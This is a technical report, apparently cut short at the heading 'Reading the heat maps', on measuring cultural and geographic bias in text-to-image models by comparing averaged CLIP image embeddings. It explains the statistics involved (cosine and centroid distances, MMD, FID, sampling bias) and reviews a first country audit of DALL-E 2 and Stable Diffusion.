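# Measuring cultural and geographic representation in generated images with averaged CLIP embeddings

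## Default images, CLIP vectors and the meanings of representation

A text-to-image model produces images from a written prompt. Even when the prompt names no country, the people, clothes, buildings and food in the image have to look like those of some place. Researchers have tried several ways of estimating which place. One uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers. The researcher averages these lists for a set of images whose prompt names no place, does the same for a set whose prompt names a country, and measures the distance between the two averages.

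*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) introduced a way to compare a model's images of a particular country with its default images, the ones it generates when the prompt names no country. For example, a researcher generates 250 images from the prompt "a wedding" and 250 from "a wedding in Nigeria". CLIP's image network converts each image into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The researcher averages the vectors in each set, position by position, to get the set's centroid, then calculates the distance between the two centroids. With further sets for Germany, India or Brazil, the researcher can rank countries by how close their centroids are to the default one. The paper took a short distance to mean that the country is well represented.

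In this report, "a wedding" is a default prompt because it names no location, and the images generated from it are default images. "A wedding in Nigeria" is a location prompt. The centroid distance is the distance between the average CLIP embeddings of the two sets of images.

### Prompts without a place

Text-to-image models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, with the prompt guiding each step. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a single prompt can produce a range of images. The wedding example needs hundreds of pictures because one reveals little about that range.

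A sentence can leave out details that a picture usually has to show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example of a man counting money in a car. The look of the banknotes, the licence plate and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on the country, and the sentence mentions none of them. Weddings, places of worship and breakfasts vary at least as much. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to rely on correlations in its training data when a prompt leaves such details out. If most captioned wedding photographs on the web show a white dress, a user who asks for a wedding is likely to get one with a white dress.

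These defaults now reach many people. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

It is less clear what a model should do with an open prompt. Hutchinson and colleagues describe two policies. Under "ambiguity in, ambiguity out", the image stays as vague as the text, for instance by using stick figures or turning faces away from the viewer. Under "ambiguity in, diversity out", the system returns a set of images that together cover the possible readings. The second policy seems more practical for weddings, but someone still has to decide whose weddings to include and in what proportions, which could be based on population, number of weddings, equal shares for every country, or where the user lives. That decision needs other grounds, because centroid distances can show that Germany lies nearer to the default than Nigeria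 does, but not whether the two should be equally near.

A default prompt also carries cultural cues, because it has to be in some language. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) tests models with "noun-only" prompts in many languages and treats the prompt's language as a reason to expect particular cultural details. On that view, a user who types the Japanese word for "wedding" has already given some indication of where the wedding is. The same may be true of English, which would make "a wedding" a weaker kind of location prompt. Calling the English default "neutral" therefore assumes something about what English-speaking users mean.

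Ideally, the default prompt and the prompt that names a place should differ only in the place name. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked for "a typical" house or wedding when they named a country, but left out "typical" when they did not. They reasonably wanted the most common form of the thing in that country, but any difference between their two sets of images may come partly from the extra word.

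### How CLIP turns an image into a vector

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP at OpenAI and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. They started the search list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so the collection leans towards English.

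CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces a vector, or embedding, of the same length, so one can compare an image with a sentence directly. In training, the encoders receive a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Combining every image in the batch with every caption gives about 1.07 billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs get similar vectors and the wrong pairs get dissimilar ones.

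In more detail, write x<sub>i</sub> for the vector of image i and t<sub>j</sub> for the vector of caption j. The probability that CLIP assigns to caption j as the partner of image i is

p(j | i) = exp(s · cos(x<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>j</sub>)) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(s · cos(x<sub>i</sub>, t<sub>k</sub>)),

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch, cos is the cosine similarity explained below, and s is a scale factor that the training also adjusts, up to a limit of 100. The training pushes up the probability of the true caption for each image. It does the same in the other direction, from each caption to the images, and gives the two halves equal weight. What counts is whether the true caption beats its rivals, and by how much. With s at its limit, a lead of only 0.01 in cosine makes one caption about 2.7 times as probable as another.

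Two wedding photographs end up with similar vectors because training pulled them towards similar captions, not because it compared them with each other. Training therefore encourages the encoder to register what people tend to mention in captions, and whatever goes along with it, more than other features of an image. Whether this includes the difference between a Yoruba and an Igbo ceremony depends on how often captions on the web made that distinction.

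Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, which differ in size and design. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes one of them, ViT-B/32. Its image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, passes the patches through 12 layers of processing and outputs a vector of 512 numbers. The picture contains about 150,000 colour values, so the encoder discards most of the detail. These 512 numbers have no labels, so a researcher can't check position 214 to see whether the picture contains a veil, and learns something only by comparing whole vectors.

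The usual way to compare them is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To compute it, multiply the vectors position by position, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers instead of 512, and two images had the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). The sum of the products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and each vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. The cosine similarity is therefore 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, here 0.04. A third image at (4, −3) would be at a right angle to (3, 4), with similarity 0 and distance 1. An image at (6, 8) would have similarity 1 to (3, 4) and distance 0, because the two vectors point in the same direction and cosine similarity ignores length.

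### Comparing images with images, and images with text

CLIP places images and sentences in the same space, so it can compare images with text or with other images, and these two comparisons are easy to confuse. Centroid distance compares images with images. The prompts "a wedding" and "a wedding in Nigeria" determine which images the model generates, but the distance calculation doesn't use them or CLIP's text encoder.

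CLIPScore compares an image with a text. Hessel and colleagues proposed it for judging captions, and researchers have since used it to check whether a generated image fits its prompt. For an image vector v and a caption vector c, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

The raw cosines ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4, so they are multiplied by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. An image and a caption with a cosine of 0.3 thus score 0.75, a fairly good match. A cosine of 0.3 between two images does not indicate a fairly good match.

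Another way to study default weddings is to measure how well each default image matches the sentence "a wedding in Nigeria". Basu and colleagues tried a measure of this type, which depends on what CLIP's text encoder has learned about the word "Nigeria". Centroid distance avoids that dependence, but it depends instead on how the text-to-image model under test depicts Nigeria. A third option is to compare the generated images with photographs of real Nigerian weddings. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 300 cultural artefacts, has one score for the similarity of generated images to real ones and another for their similarity to other generated images. The second takes much less work, since nobody has to collect and check photographs, but it contains no information from outside the model about what the artefact looks like. Both points also apply to centroid distance.

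### Four meanings of representation

A model can "represent" Nigeria well in at least four senses, and it may succeed in one while failing in the others.

Representation can mean that the default images resemble Nigeria. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports on focus groups with 36 people from Pakistan, India and Bangladesh. In one of its examples, the prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. The complaint is about which culture appears by default, since the prompt never asked for a mosque or a temple. Basu and colleagues similarly define geographical representativeness as the average rating that a country's residents give when asked how well an image reflects their own surroundings. They apply the definition to prompts that name a location as well as to default ones.

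Representation can also mean how accurately an image shows a place or thing the user has named. *Beyond Aesthetics* (Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) calls this cultural awareness, and tests it by asking people from a country whether the item in the image belongs there and how closely it matches its description. Rege and colleagues give an example of failure with banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. The name alone produced a picture of a bank, and "banku" with "Ghana" produced a picture of a man. A dumpling appeared only when the prompt also contained the word "dumpling", and it looked generic to Ghanaians. *CulturalFrames* (2025) divides accuracy into meeting explicit expectations, which the prompt states, and meeting implicit ones, which people from the culture would have without being told.

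Variety is separate from accuracy, because a model could draw one Nigerian dish perfectly and draw it every time. Kannen and colleagues call this variety cultural diversity. They look for it within a country, such as in the range of dishes generated for "Image of Nigerian dish", and across the world, such as in the range of monuments generated when the prompt names no country. Participants in Qadri and colleagues' focus groups objected that prompts about India produced mostly upper-caste, North Indian subjects. A centroid distance does not give the counts that Rege and colleagues use to describe worldwide diversity, such as how many of 100 images of "a house" show Japanese houses and how many show Canadian ones.

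Finally, good representation can mean the absence of stereotypes. For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", a participant from Pakistan had hoped for the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but the image showed a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Peshawar has dusty streets, so the image is not exactly false. The problem is which scenes the model generates repeatedly. *CulturalFrames* used one image per model and prompt, and acknowledges that annotators could hardly identify stereotypes without seeing many outputs side by side. *Back to the Communities* (2025) has evaluators compare ranges of images. It also records stereotypes separately from the match with users' expectations, which is sensible because a person may well expect the stereotype.

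Centroid distance is meant to measure how closely the default images resemble a place. It does not test accuracy, variety or stereotyping, but failures of those kinds in the location images can still change the result, because the distance is measured from those images. If a model ignored the words "in Nigeria" and drew its default weddings, the distance would be close to zero and Nigeria would appear to be very well represented. If it set every Nigerian wedding in a poor village, the distance could be large even if the default images looked much like a real wedding in Lagos.

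## What averaging keeps and what it discards

A researcher can compare 250 default images with 250 location images by calculating the cosine similarity of all 62,500 pairs and averaging the results. The researcher can also average the vectors in each set first, then compare the two centroids, as Naik and Nushi did. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, averaged over pairs, with 50 images for each prompt and therefore 2,500 pairs. The two measures differ only in how they treat variety within each set.

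### The algebra of averages

Dividing a vector by its own length gives a unit vector, which has length 1. This step leaves cosine similarities unchanged, and the cosine of two unit vectors is simply their dot product. Suppose set A has m images with unit vectors a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, and set B has n images with unit vectors b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>n</sub>. Write ā and b̄ for the two centroids. Multiplying out the averages gives

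ā · b̄ = (1/mn) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> = S(A, B),

where S(A, B) is the mean pairwise similarity. The dot product of the two centroids is therefore the same number as the average of all 62,500 cosines.

Comparing a set with itself gives ā · ā = ‖ā‖² = S(A, A), so the squared length of a centroid is the within-set similarity. This version of S(A, A) includes each image's comparison with itself, which scores 1. The centroid has length 1 if all the images are identical and is shorter if they vary, because their vectors partly cancel.

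Dividing the dot product of the centroids by their lengths, and subtracting the result from 1, gives

centroid cosine distance = 1 − S(A, B) / √(S(A, A) S(B, B)).

A researcher could also measure the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the centroids. Its square is

‖ā − b̄‖² = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 S(A, B).

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that the cosine distance between two unit vectors is exactly half their squared straight-line distance, so both distances put any list of images in the same order. Centroids are usually shorter than 1, so the two distances can rank them differently. Naik and Nushi write only "distance" and "similarity distance", which could mean either. The examples below use cosine distance unless they mention the straight-line version, and they assume that the researcher scales every vector to length 1 before averaging. Otherwise,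 images with longer vectors would count for more.

### Variety within a set

Mean pairwise similarity depends on how varied the two sets of images are, while centroid cosine distance corrects for this. Suppose the default images have a within-set similarity of 0.7, and the centroids of two countries each have a cosine of 0.95 with the default centroid, so the centroid distance is 0.05 for both. For one country, the model draws nearly the same wedding every time, with a within-set similarity of 0.9. For the other, it draws many kinds of wedding, with a within-set similarity of 0.6. The mean pairwise similarity to the default is 0.95 × √(0.7 × 0.9) = 0.75 for the repetitive country and 0.95 × √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.62 for the varied one. A study that ranked countries by mean pairwise similarity would place the repetitive country much closer to the default, even though repetition may be a sign of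 stereotyping.

However, the correction can hide differences between sets, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose set D contains two images whose vectors point at 0 and 60 degrees, and set C contains two images whose vectors both point at 30 degrees. The vectors in D are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), so its centroid is (0.75, 0.433), which points at 30 degrees and has length 0.866. C's centroid also points at 30 degrees and has length 1. The centroid cosine distance is therefore zero, although every image in D is 30 degrees away from every image in C.

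The mean pairwise similarity between D and C is the cosine of 30 degrees, or 0.866. Within D it is only (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75, or 0.5 without the self-pairs. The images in D resemble those in C more than they resemble each other because C lies in the middle of D. This could happen if half of the default weddings took place in churches and half on beaches, while a country's weddings all took place in a chapel by the sea. The straight-line distance between the centroids is 0.134 instead of zero because D's centroid is shorter than C's.

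The example also shows why a mean pairwise similarity is hard to interpret alone. For two large batches of images from the same prompt, the mean similarity between batches equals the mean similarity within each batch, which might be 0.9 for "a lighthouse" and 0.6 for "a celebration". A score of 0.6 between default and location images would therefore be a perfect match for celebrations but a poor one for lighthouses. Publishing S(A, B), S(A, A) and S(B, B) together would let readers calculate either measure and see how varied each set is.

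### Shares, shifts and directions

It is tempting to read a small distance as a large share, as if a short distance to Nigeria meant that many of the default weddings looked Nigerian. A simple mixture shows how loosely the two are connected. Suppose there are only two types of wedding image, every image of a type has the same vector, and the cosine between the types is 0.6. All the location images are of the second type, which makes up a share p of the default set. The cosine between the default centroid and the second type is then

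(0.6 + 0.4p) / √(1 − 0.8p(1 − p)).

| Share of the second type in the default set | Centroid distance to the second type | Mean pairwise similarity to the second type |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.336 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.272 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.106 | 0.80 |

The distance falls as the share rises, as a user of the measure would hope. But the scale depends on the cosine between the types. If that cosine were 0.9 instead of 0.6, a default set with no images of the second type would lie at a distance of 0.10, slightly closer than the set in the table where half the images are of the second type. A country whose weddings look much like American ones can therefore have a short distance even if none of the default images show it.

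A uniform shift can also produce the same distance as a mixture. In the example, the two types are about 53 degrees apart. If every default image moved about 10 degrees from the first type towards the second, the distance would be 0.272, the same as when 20% of the images are fully of the second type. A user who asks for five weddings would get, on average, one of the second type under the mixture, but only the first type, with slightly different flowers or light, under the shift. Within-set similarity separates these two idealised cases, since it is 0.872 for the mixture and 1 for the shift. Real images also vary in camera angle, weather and number of guests, so a low within-set similarity doesn't prove that there is a cultural mixture.

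A distance also has no direction. In Naik and Nushi's heat map, weddings drawn by DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, are 0.03 from the default for Russia, Brazil and Germany alike. Two centroids that are both 0.03 from a third can coincide, or they can lie on opposite sides of it, almost 0.12 apart. The heat map therefore doesn't show whether Russian, Brazilian and German weddings differ from the default in the same way. A researcher could find out by calculating the distances between the countries' own centroids, but would still have to look at the pictures to learn whether the difference lies in the clothes, the buildings or the colour of the sky.

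### How many images an average needs

A centroid of 250 images is an estimate of the average over all the images that the model might produce for the prompt. Write μ<sub>A</sub> for that long-run average and Σ<sub>A</sub> for the covariance matrix of the vectors. The trace of this matrix, tr(Σ<sub>A</sub>), is the sum of the variances at all 512 positions. The expected squared error of a centroid of m independent images is tr(Σ<sub>A</sub>)/m. The errors of the two centroids add up, which gives

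E‖ā − b̄‖² = ‖μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>‖² + tr(Σ<sub>A</sub>)/m + tr(Σ<sub>B</sub>)/n.

The last two terms are never negative, so samples look further apart on average than the underlying distributions are. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, use the fact that the average squared distance of vectors from their mean equals the trace of their covariance matrix. For unit vectors, the trace is therefore 1 − ‖μ<sub>A</sub>‖², or one minus the expected similarity of two separate images from the same prompt. If that similarity is 0.7, the trace is 0.3, and each set of five images adds 0.3/5 = 0.06 to the squared distance.

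The table gives the effect for two sets of images from the same prompt, so their true distance is zero. The last column comes from putting expected values into the formula for centroid cosine distance. With five images per set, S(A, B) is 0.70, S(A, A) is 0.76 because of the self-pairs, and the distance is about 1 − 0.70/0.76, or 0.08.

| Images in each set | Expected squared distance | Approximate cosine distance |
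|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.028 |
| 250 | 0.0024 | 0.0017 |

The smallest distances Naik and Nushi report for weddings are 0.02, for the United States. Under these assumptions, two batches of 15 images from the same prompt would look further apart than that. With the 250 images they used, the bias is too small to affect most figures rounded to two decimals.

With few images, the bias can also change the ranking of countries, because it is larger for a country whose images are more varied. Suppose a varied country has a true squared distance of 0.10 and a trace of 0.5, and a uniform country has a true squared distance of 0.12 and a trace of 0.1. With five images each, the bias adds 0.10 to the varied country's squared distance and 0.02 to the uniform country's. The expected values are then 0.20 and 0.14, plus a contribution from the default set that is the same for both,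 so the varied country wrongly ranks as farther from the default. With 250 images each, the expected values are in the correct order.

The squared straight-line distance is no longer biased if the averages within each set leave out pairs that match an image with itself. The corrected estimate can be slightly negative when two sets are nearly identical, because an unbiased estimate of zero falls below zero about half the time. Mean pairwise similarity needs no correction because it never pairs an image with itself. Both measures still have random error, and five images give an unreliable result with or without the bias.

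The formulas assume that the images are independent. If a researcher generates the default and location images from the same starting noise, matching pairs may share a layout, and the errors of the two centroids partly cancel. If 250 images come from only five prompt wordings, they contain less information about wording in general than 250 independent images would.

### Baselines and significance tests

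The simplest check on a distance is to estimate how large it would be by chance. A researcher can split the default images at random into two halves, calculate the distance between their centroids, and repeat this many times. If distances to Germany are no larger than those between halves, the images give no evidence of a difference. However, each half has only 125 images, so its centroid has twice the sampling variance of the full set's, which makes the baseline too high. Generating a second batch of 250 default images and comparing it with the first avoids this problem.

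Such baselines can be large. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) examined the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used score for how far generated images lie from real ones. In one comparison, two sets of real images of the same kind had an FID of about 24 when each set contained 2,000 images, and about 2 when each contained 25,000. A reader who saw only the score of 24 might think the two sets contained different kinds of images.

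A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. The researcher draws 250 images at random from the existing 250, allowing repeats, recalculates the distance, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. This works well for testing whether Nigeria is further from the default than Germany, as long as each round uses the same redrawn default set for both countries. It is unreliable for small distances, because redrawing adds sampling error to the error already in the original sample. For two sets of five images from the same prompt, the true distance is zero, but with the trace of 0.3 used above, the squared distance is 0.12 on average, and the bootstrap values centre on about 0.22 and can all lie above zero.

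A permutation test is better suited to the question of whether there is any difference at all. The researcher pools the default and location images, shuffles the labels, and calculates the distance between the two shuffled groups. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled distances at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Very small sets also limit how low the p-value can go, because ten images can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways.

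A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference, but the difference may still be small or unrelated to culture. With enough images, even adding a word such as "typical" to the prompt is likely to produce a significant result. Running many tests also produces false positives. Naik and Nushi's heat map of events covers eight kinds of event in 12 countries, which makes 96 comparisons for each model. If none of the differences were real, a threshold of 0.05 would still produce about five significant results.

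### Distances that use more than the average

Statisticians have more general ways to compare two sets, and centroid distance turns out to be the simplest member of one family. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two vectors. In the form that Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, use, the squared MMD between distributions P and Q is

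MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x · y, this is exactly the squared straight-line distance between the two long-run averages. Two distributions with the same average then have an MMD of zero, however different they are otherwise. Other kernels also depend on the shape of the distributions.

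Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which applies MMD to CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), with σ = 10.

CMMD leaves out self-pairs, so its estimate is unbiased, and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it readable. In the original paper's tests, it gave stable values with small sets of images, whereas FID needed more than 20,000. *M3-Score* (2026), a proposal for evaluating generated X-ray and other medical images, also describes CMMD as unbiased and sample-efficient.

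For vectors of length 1, CMMD measures nearly the same thing as centroid distance. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so the kernel equals exp(−(1 − cos(x, y))/100). The exponent lies between −0.02 and 0, where the exponential function is almost a straight line, so the kernel is close to a constant plus cos(x, y)/100. The constants cancel in the MMD formula, which leaves about one hundredth of the squared centroid distance. CMMD multiplies this by 1,000, so it is about ten times the squared straight-line distance between the centroids.

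This is in tension with the argument for the Gaussian kernel in the *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), which writes the kernel as an infinite series of powers of the dot product and concludes that it can detect differences of any order. That is true in principle for every value of σ. But with σ = 10, the weights on higher powers fall so quickly that differences beyond the average can add at most about 0.1 to a CMMD. Jayasumana and colleagues report values mostly between 0.6 and 1.2 for image generators.

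Suppose the embeddings of two images lie 30 degrees to the left and right of a central direction, and those of two others lie 30 degrees above and below it. The two pairs have the same centroid, although no image in one matches an image in the other. If each pair is treated as a complete distribution, the centroid distance is zero and the CMMD, which uses a kernel width of 10, is 0.006. Chen sets the width of one of his kernels to the median distance between the pooled images. That distance is 0.71 here, and using it as the width would give about 155 on the same scale. A researcher who wants to detect more than a difference in averages should therefore choose a much narrower kernel than CMMD's, even though Jayasumana and colleagues found that the width made little difference to the trends in their tests.

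The close relationship also makes their results informative about centroid distance. They compared a full version of Muse, Google's image generator, with a version that stopped refining early and produced worse pictures. Human raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons. Its CMMD from real photographs was 0.721, against 0.951 for the early-stopped version. These values correspond to squared centroid distances of about 0.07 and 0.10. Poorer image quality alone can evidently move a centroid. If a model draws Nigerian weddings less skilfully than German ones, part of Nigeria's distance may reflect lower image quality.

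The Fréchet distance, on which FID relies, adds a comparison of spread to the comparison of averages:

‖μ<sub>P</sub> − μ<sub>Q</sub>‖² + tr(Σ<sub>P</sub> + Σ<sub>Q</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>P</sub>Σ<sub>Q</sub>)<sup>1/2</sup>).

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between the two sets' centroids, and the second is zero when their covariance matrices are equal. FID uses vectors of 2,048 numbers from Inception, an image classifier, and treats each set as if it followed a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes the score as an easily computed stand-in that is most trustworthy when the features, image preparation and sample size are all controlled.

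Adding covariance to the measure still doesn't capture the full shape of a distribution. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) points out that two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but very different shapes, and that changing the encoder does not help. Chen demonstrated this by adjusting 512 images of random noise until the mean and covariance of their Inception vectors matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs. Comparing centroids is an even weaker test, because only the means have to match.

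The Fréchet distance also needs many more images, since it requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix, which has about 131,000 distinct entries for a CLIP vector of 512 numbers. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) constructs a case in which two distributions have true Fréchet distances of 1,123.0 and 1,114.8 from a reference. With 50,000 samples, the estimates were about 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and their order was wrong in all 100 repetitions. For studies with 50 or 250 images per prompt, a centroid distance together with the two within-set similarities is a sounder choice.

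Chen's own method keeps the similarity within each set separate instead of merging the two into one score, so the result also shows which set is more varied. For cultural representation, this would distinguish a country whose images are more repetitive than the default from one whose images are more diverse.

### Why CLIP similarities start well above zero

CLIP's image vectors occupy a narrow cone, all pointing in roughly the same direction, so a cosine of 0.5 does not mean that two images are half alike. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used CLIP's image encoder to compute the cosines between all pairs of 5,000 varied photographs. The average was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. If the vectors pointed in random directions in a space of 512 dimensions, the cosines would average zero and most would lie within 0.05 of it.

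The cone has little to do with the content of the photographs. Liang and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights and found even higher cosines, averaging up to 0.99 for one type of network. Random noise as input also produced a cone. They trace the effect to the non-linear steps between a network's layers, which tend to turn vectors towards each other. Training on captions only partly spreads the image vectors out again.

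Two unrelated pictures typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.47, so their cosine distance is about 0.53 instead of 1. The range for centroids is narrower still. Suppose two sets of images have nothing in common, so that their mean pairwise similarity is 0.47, and each has a within-set similarity of 0.7. Their centroid distance is then 1 − 0.47/0.7 = 0.33. Naik and Nushi report the same distance between default and Nigerian weddings for Stable Diffusion. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 0.47 and the 0.33 come from papers that may have used different versions of CLIP, and a within-set similarity of 0.9 would give 0.48. The example still shows that a distance of 0.33, which looks modest on a scale from 0 to 1, can be close to the largest value to expect in practice.

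Subtracting the average vector of a large, general collection of images before calculating cosines makes the scale easier to read, but the results then depend on the choice of collection. If that average has a squared length of 0.47 and two images both have a dot product of 0.47 with it, the subtraction changes a cosine of 0.8 between them to (0.8 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47) = 0.62, and a cosine of 0.47 to zero. It doesn't change the straight-line distance between two centroids, because it moves both by the same amount.

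The cone's off-centre position also affects how common and rare subjects score. Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP places common subjects nearer to the average image vector and rare ones further out. They also found that an image's cosine with the average vector predicted its mean similarity to all the other images, with a correlation of 0.9998. This is expected, because the mean of a vector's dot products with many others equals its dot product with their mean. It implies that images of common subjects score higher against almost any set. If German weddings are more common than Papua New Guinean ones in CLIP's training data, they may score higher against the default for that reason alone.

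Caption vectors occupy a separate cone from image vectors. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two groups and called it the modality gap. Researchers still disagree about its cause, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations that range from the starting weights to insufficient training. The gap helps explain why an image and a matching caption may have a cosine similarity of only 0.3, lower than that of two unrelated photographs.

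### Can the cosines be arbitrary?

A more basic objection is that the cosine between two learned vectors may have no definite meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender systems that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, such as a film. The dot product of a user's vector and an item's vector predicts whether the user will like the item. For one common way of training such a system, they proved that you can stretch any coordinate of the item vectors and shrink the same coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor without changing any prediction.

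Rescaling the vectors can change the cosines between items without changing the predictions. For example, two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and for a user with the vector (2, 1) the predictions are 3 and 1. Multiplying the first number of each item vector by 3 and dividing the user's first number by 3 turns the items into (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is now 0.8, but the predictions are still 3 and 1. Training doesn't favour either version, so whether the items appear unrelated or very similar is arbitrary. Steck and colleagues found a scaling that made every item completely dissimilar to every other. They expect similar problems in deep networks, although their proofs cover only linear models.

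CLIP largely avoids this problem. Steck and colleagues suggest training with cosine similarity as a remedy, and CLIP is trained this way. Bouhsine argues that scaling the vectors to length 1 during training prevents them from being stretched, because stretched vectors would no longer have length 1. Scaling them only after training would not be enough.

CLIP's training, however, uses cosines between images and captions, while centroid distance uses cosines between images. *Cross the Gap* (2025) argues that cosines between images are uncalibrated, since two vectors can be equally close to a third without being close to each other. *IsoCLIP* (2026) also argues that CLIP's training does not align images with each other. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) replies that each image is tied to many captions at once. An image's cosines with 512 captions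 whose vectors are linearly independent are enough to solve for all 512 numbers in the image's vector, and the images' vectors determine the cosines between them.

Herzog and Wang's reply seems right, but it shows only that the cosines between images are not arbitrary once the cosines between images and captions are fixed. It doesn't show that the cosines between images match what people mean by similar. CLIP is trained to give an image a higher cosine with its true caption than with other captions, and many different sets of cosines would achieve that.

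Herzog and Wang used one image to search a set of cat and dog photographs for others of the same animal. CLIP scored 87.1 out of 100, compared with 81.8 and 84.3 for two versions of DINO, a network that learns from images without captions, so the errors are not peculiar to CLIP. They attribute the errors to the vectors recording the setting as well as the animal, so a cat on a sofa can reasonably be closer to a dog on a sofa than to a cat in the snow.

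The best argument for averaging is that it reduces the influence of incidental details in individual images. When Herzog and Wang classified images by comparing them with the average CLIP vector of each class, accuracy across 11 datasets rose from 43.4% with one example per class to 73.5% with 16. Details such as sofas and snow cancel out when two centroids are compared if they occur equally often in both classes. But if a model puts all its Nigerian weddings on dusty ground and all its default weddings on lawns, the ground becomes part of the distance between the centroids.

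## The first country audit with averaged embeddings

Naik and Nushi, who worked at Microsoft, tested DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion. Most of their paper is about how the models depict gender, race and age, and a smaller part compares countries. Their main geographic finding is that the default images were closest to images of the United States and Germany and furthest from those of Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, count the study among the first on social bias in text-to-image models and repeat the finding about the United States and Germany. The complete tables support Naik and Nushi's finding about the most distant countries, but are less clear about the closest ones.

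### Countries, situations and flags

Naik and Nushi chose the two most populous countries on each continent except Antarctica: Nigeria and Ethiopia, China and India, Russia and Germany, the United States and Mexico, Brazil and Colombia, and Australia and Papua New Guinea. This rule leaves out Britain, Canada, France and Italy, so Germany may be close to the default only because it is the nearest available match for a broader Western look.

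The situations fall into six categories: events, food, institutions, clothing, places and community. They include weddings, breakfasts, gas stations, babies and "a man in a business attire". The tables cover 64 situations for DALL-E 2 and 65 for Stable Diffusion, because only the Stable Diffusion set includes "family". Each situation has one default prompt and 12 location prompts of the form "a [situation] in [country]". With 250 images per prompt, the whole comparison used about 420,000 images.

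Naik and Nushi also began every prompt with "a portrait of" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of" for Stable Diffusion, because they found that each model drew better human faces with that opening. The opening should not favour any country within one model, since the default and location prompts share it, but it is a difference in method when the two models are compared.

They also tried adjectives, such as "Ethiopian" or "American", but dropped them because the countries' flags dominated the images. A flag on the wall moves the centroid of "an Ethiopian breakfast" away from that of "breakfast" even if the food is identical, so the distance would mostly reflect how the model reacts to the adjective. Other researchers do use adjectives, as Kannen and colleagues do in the prompt "Image of Nigerian dish", so two studies of the same model could report different distances only because their prompts are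 worded differently. The wording "in Ethiopia" presumably produces fewer flags, but Naik and Nushi do not report flag counts for either wording.

### Reading the heat maps

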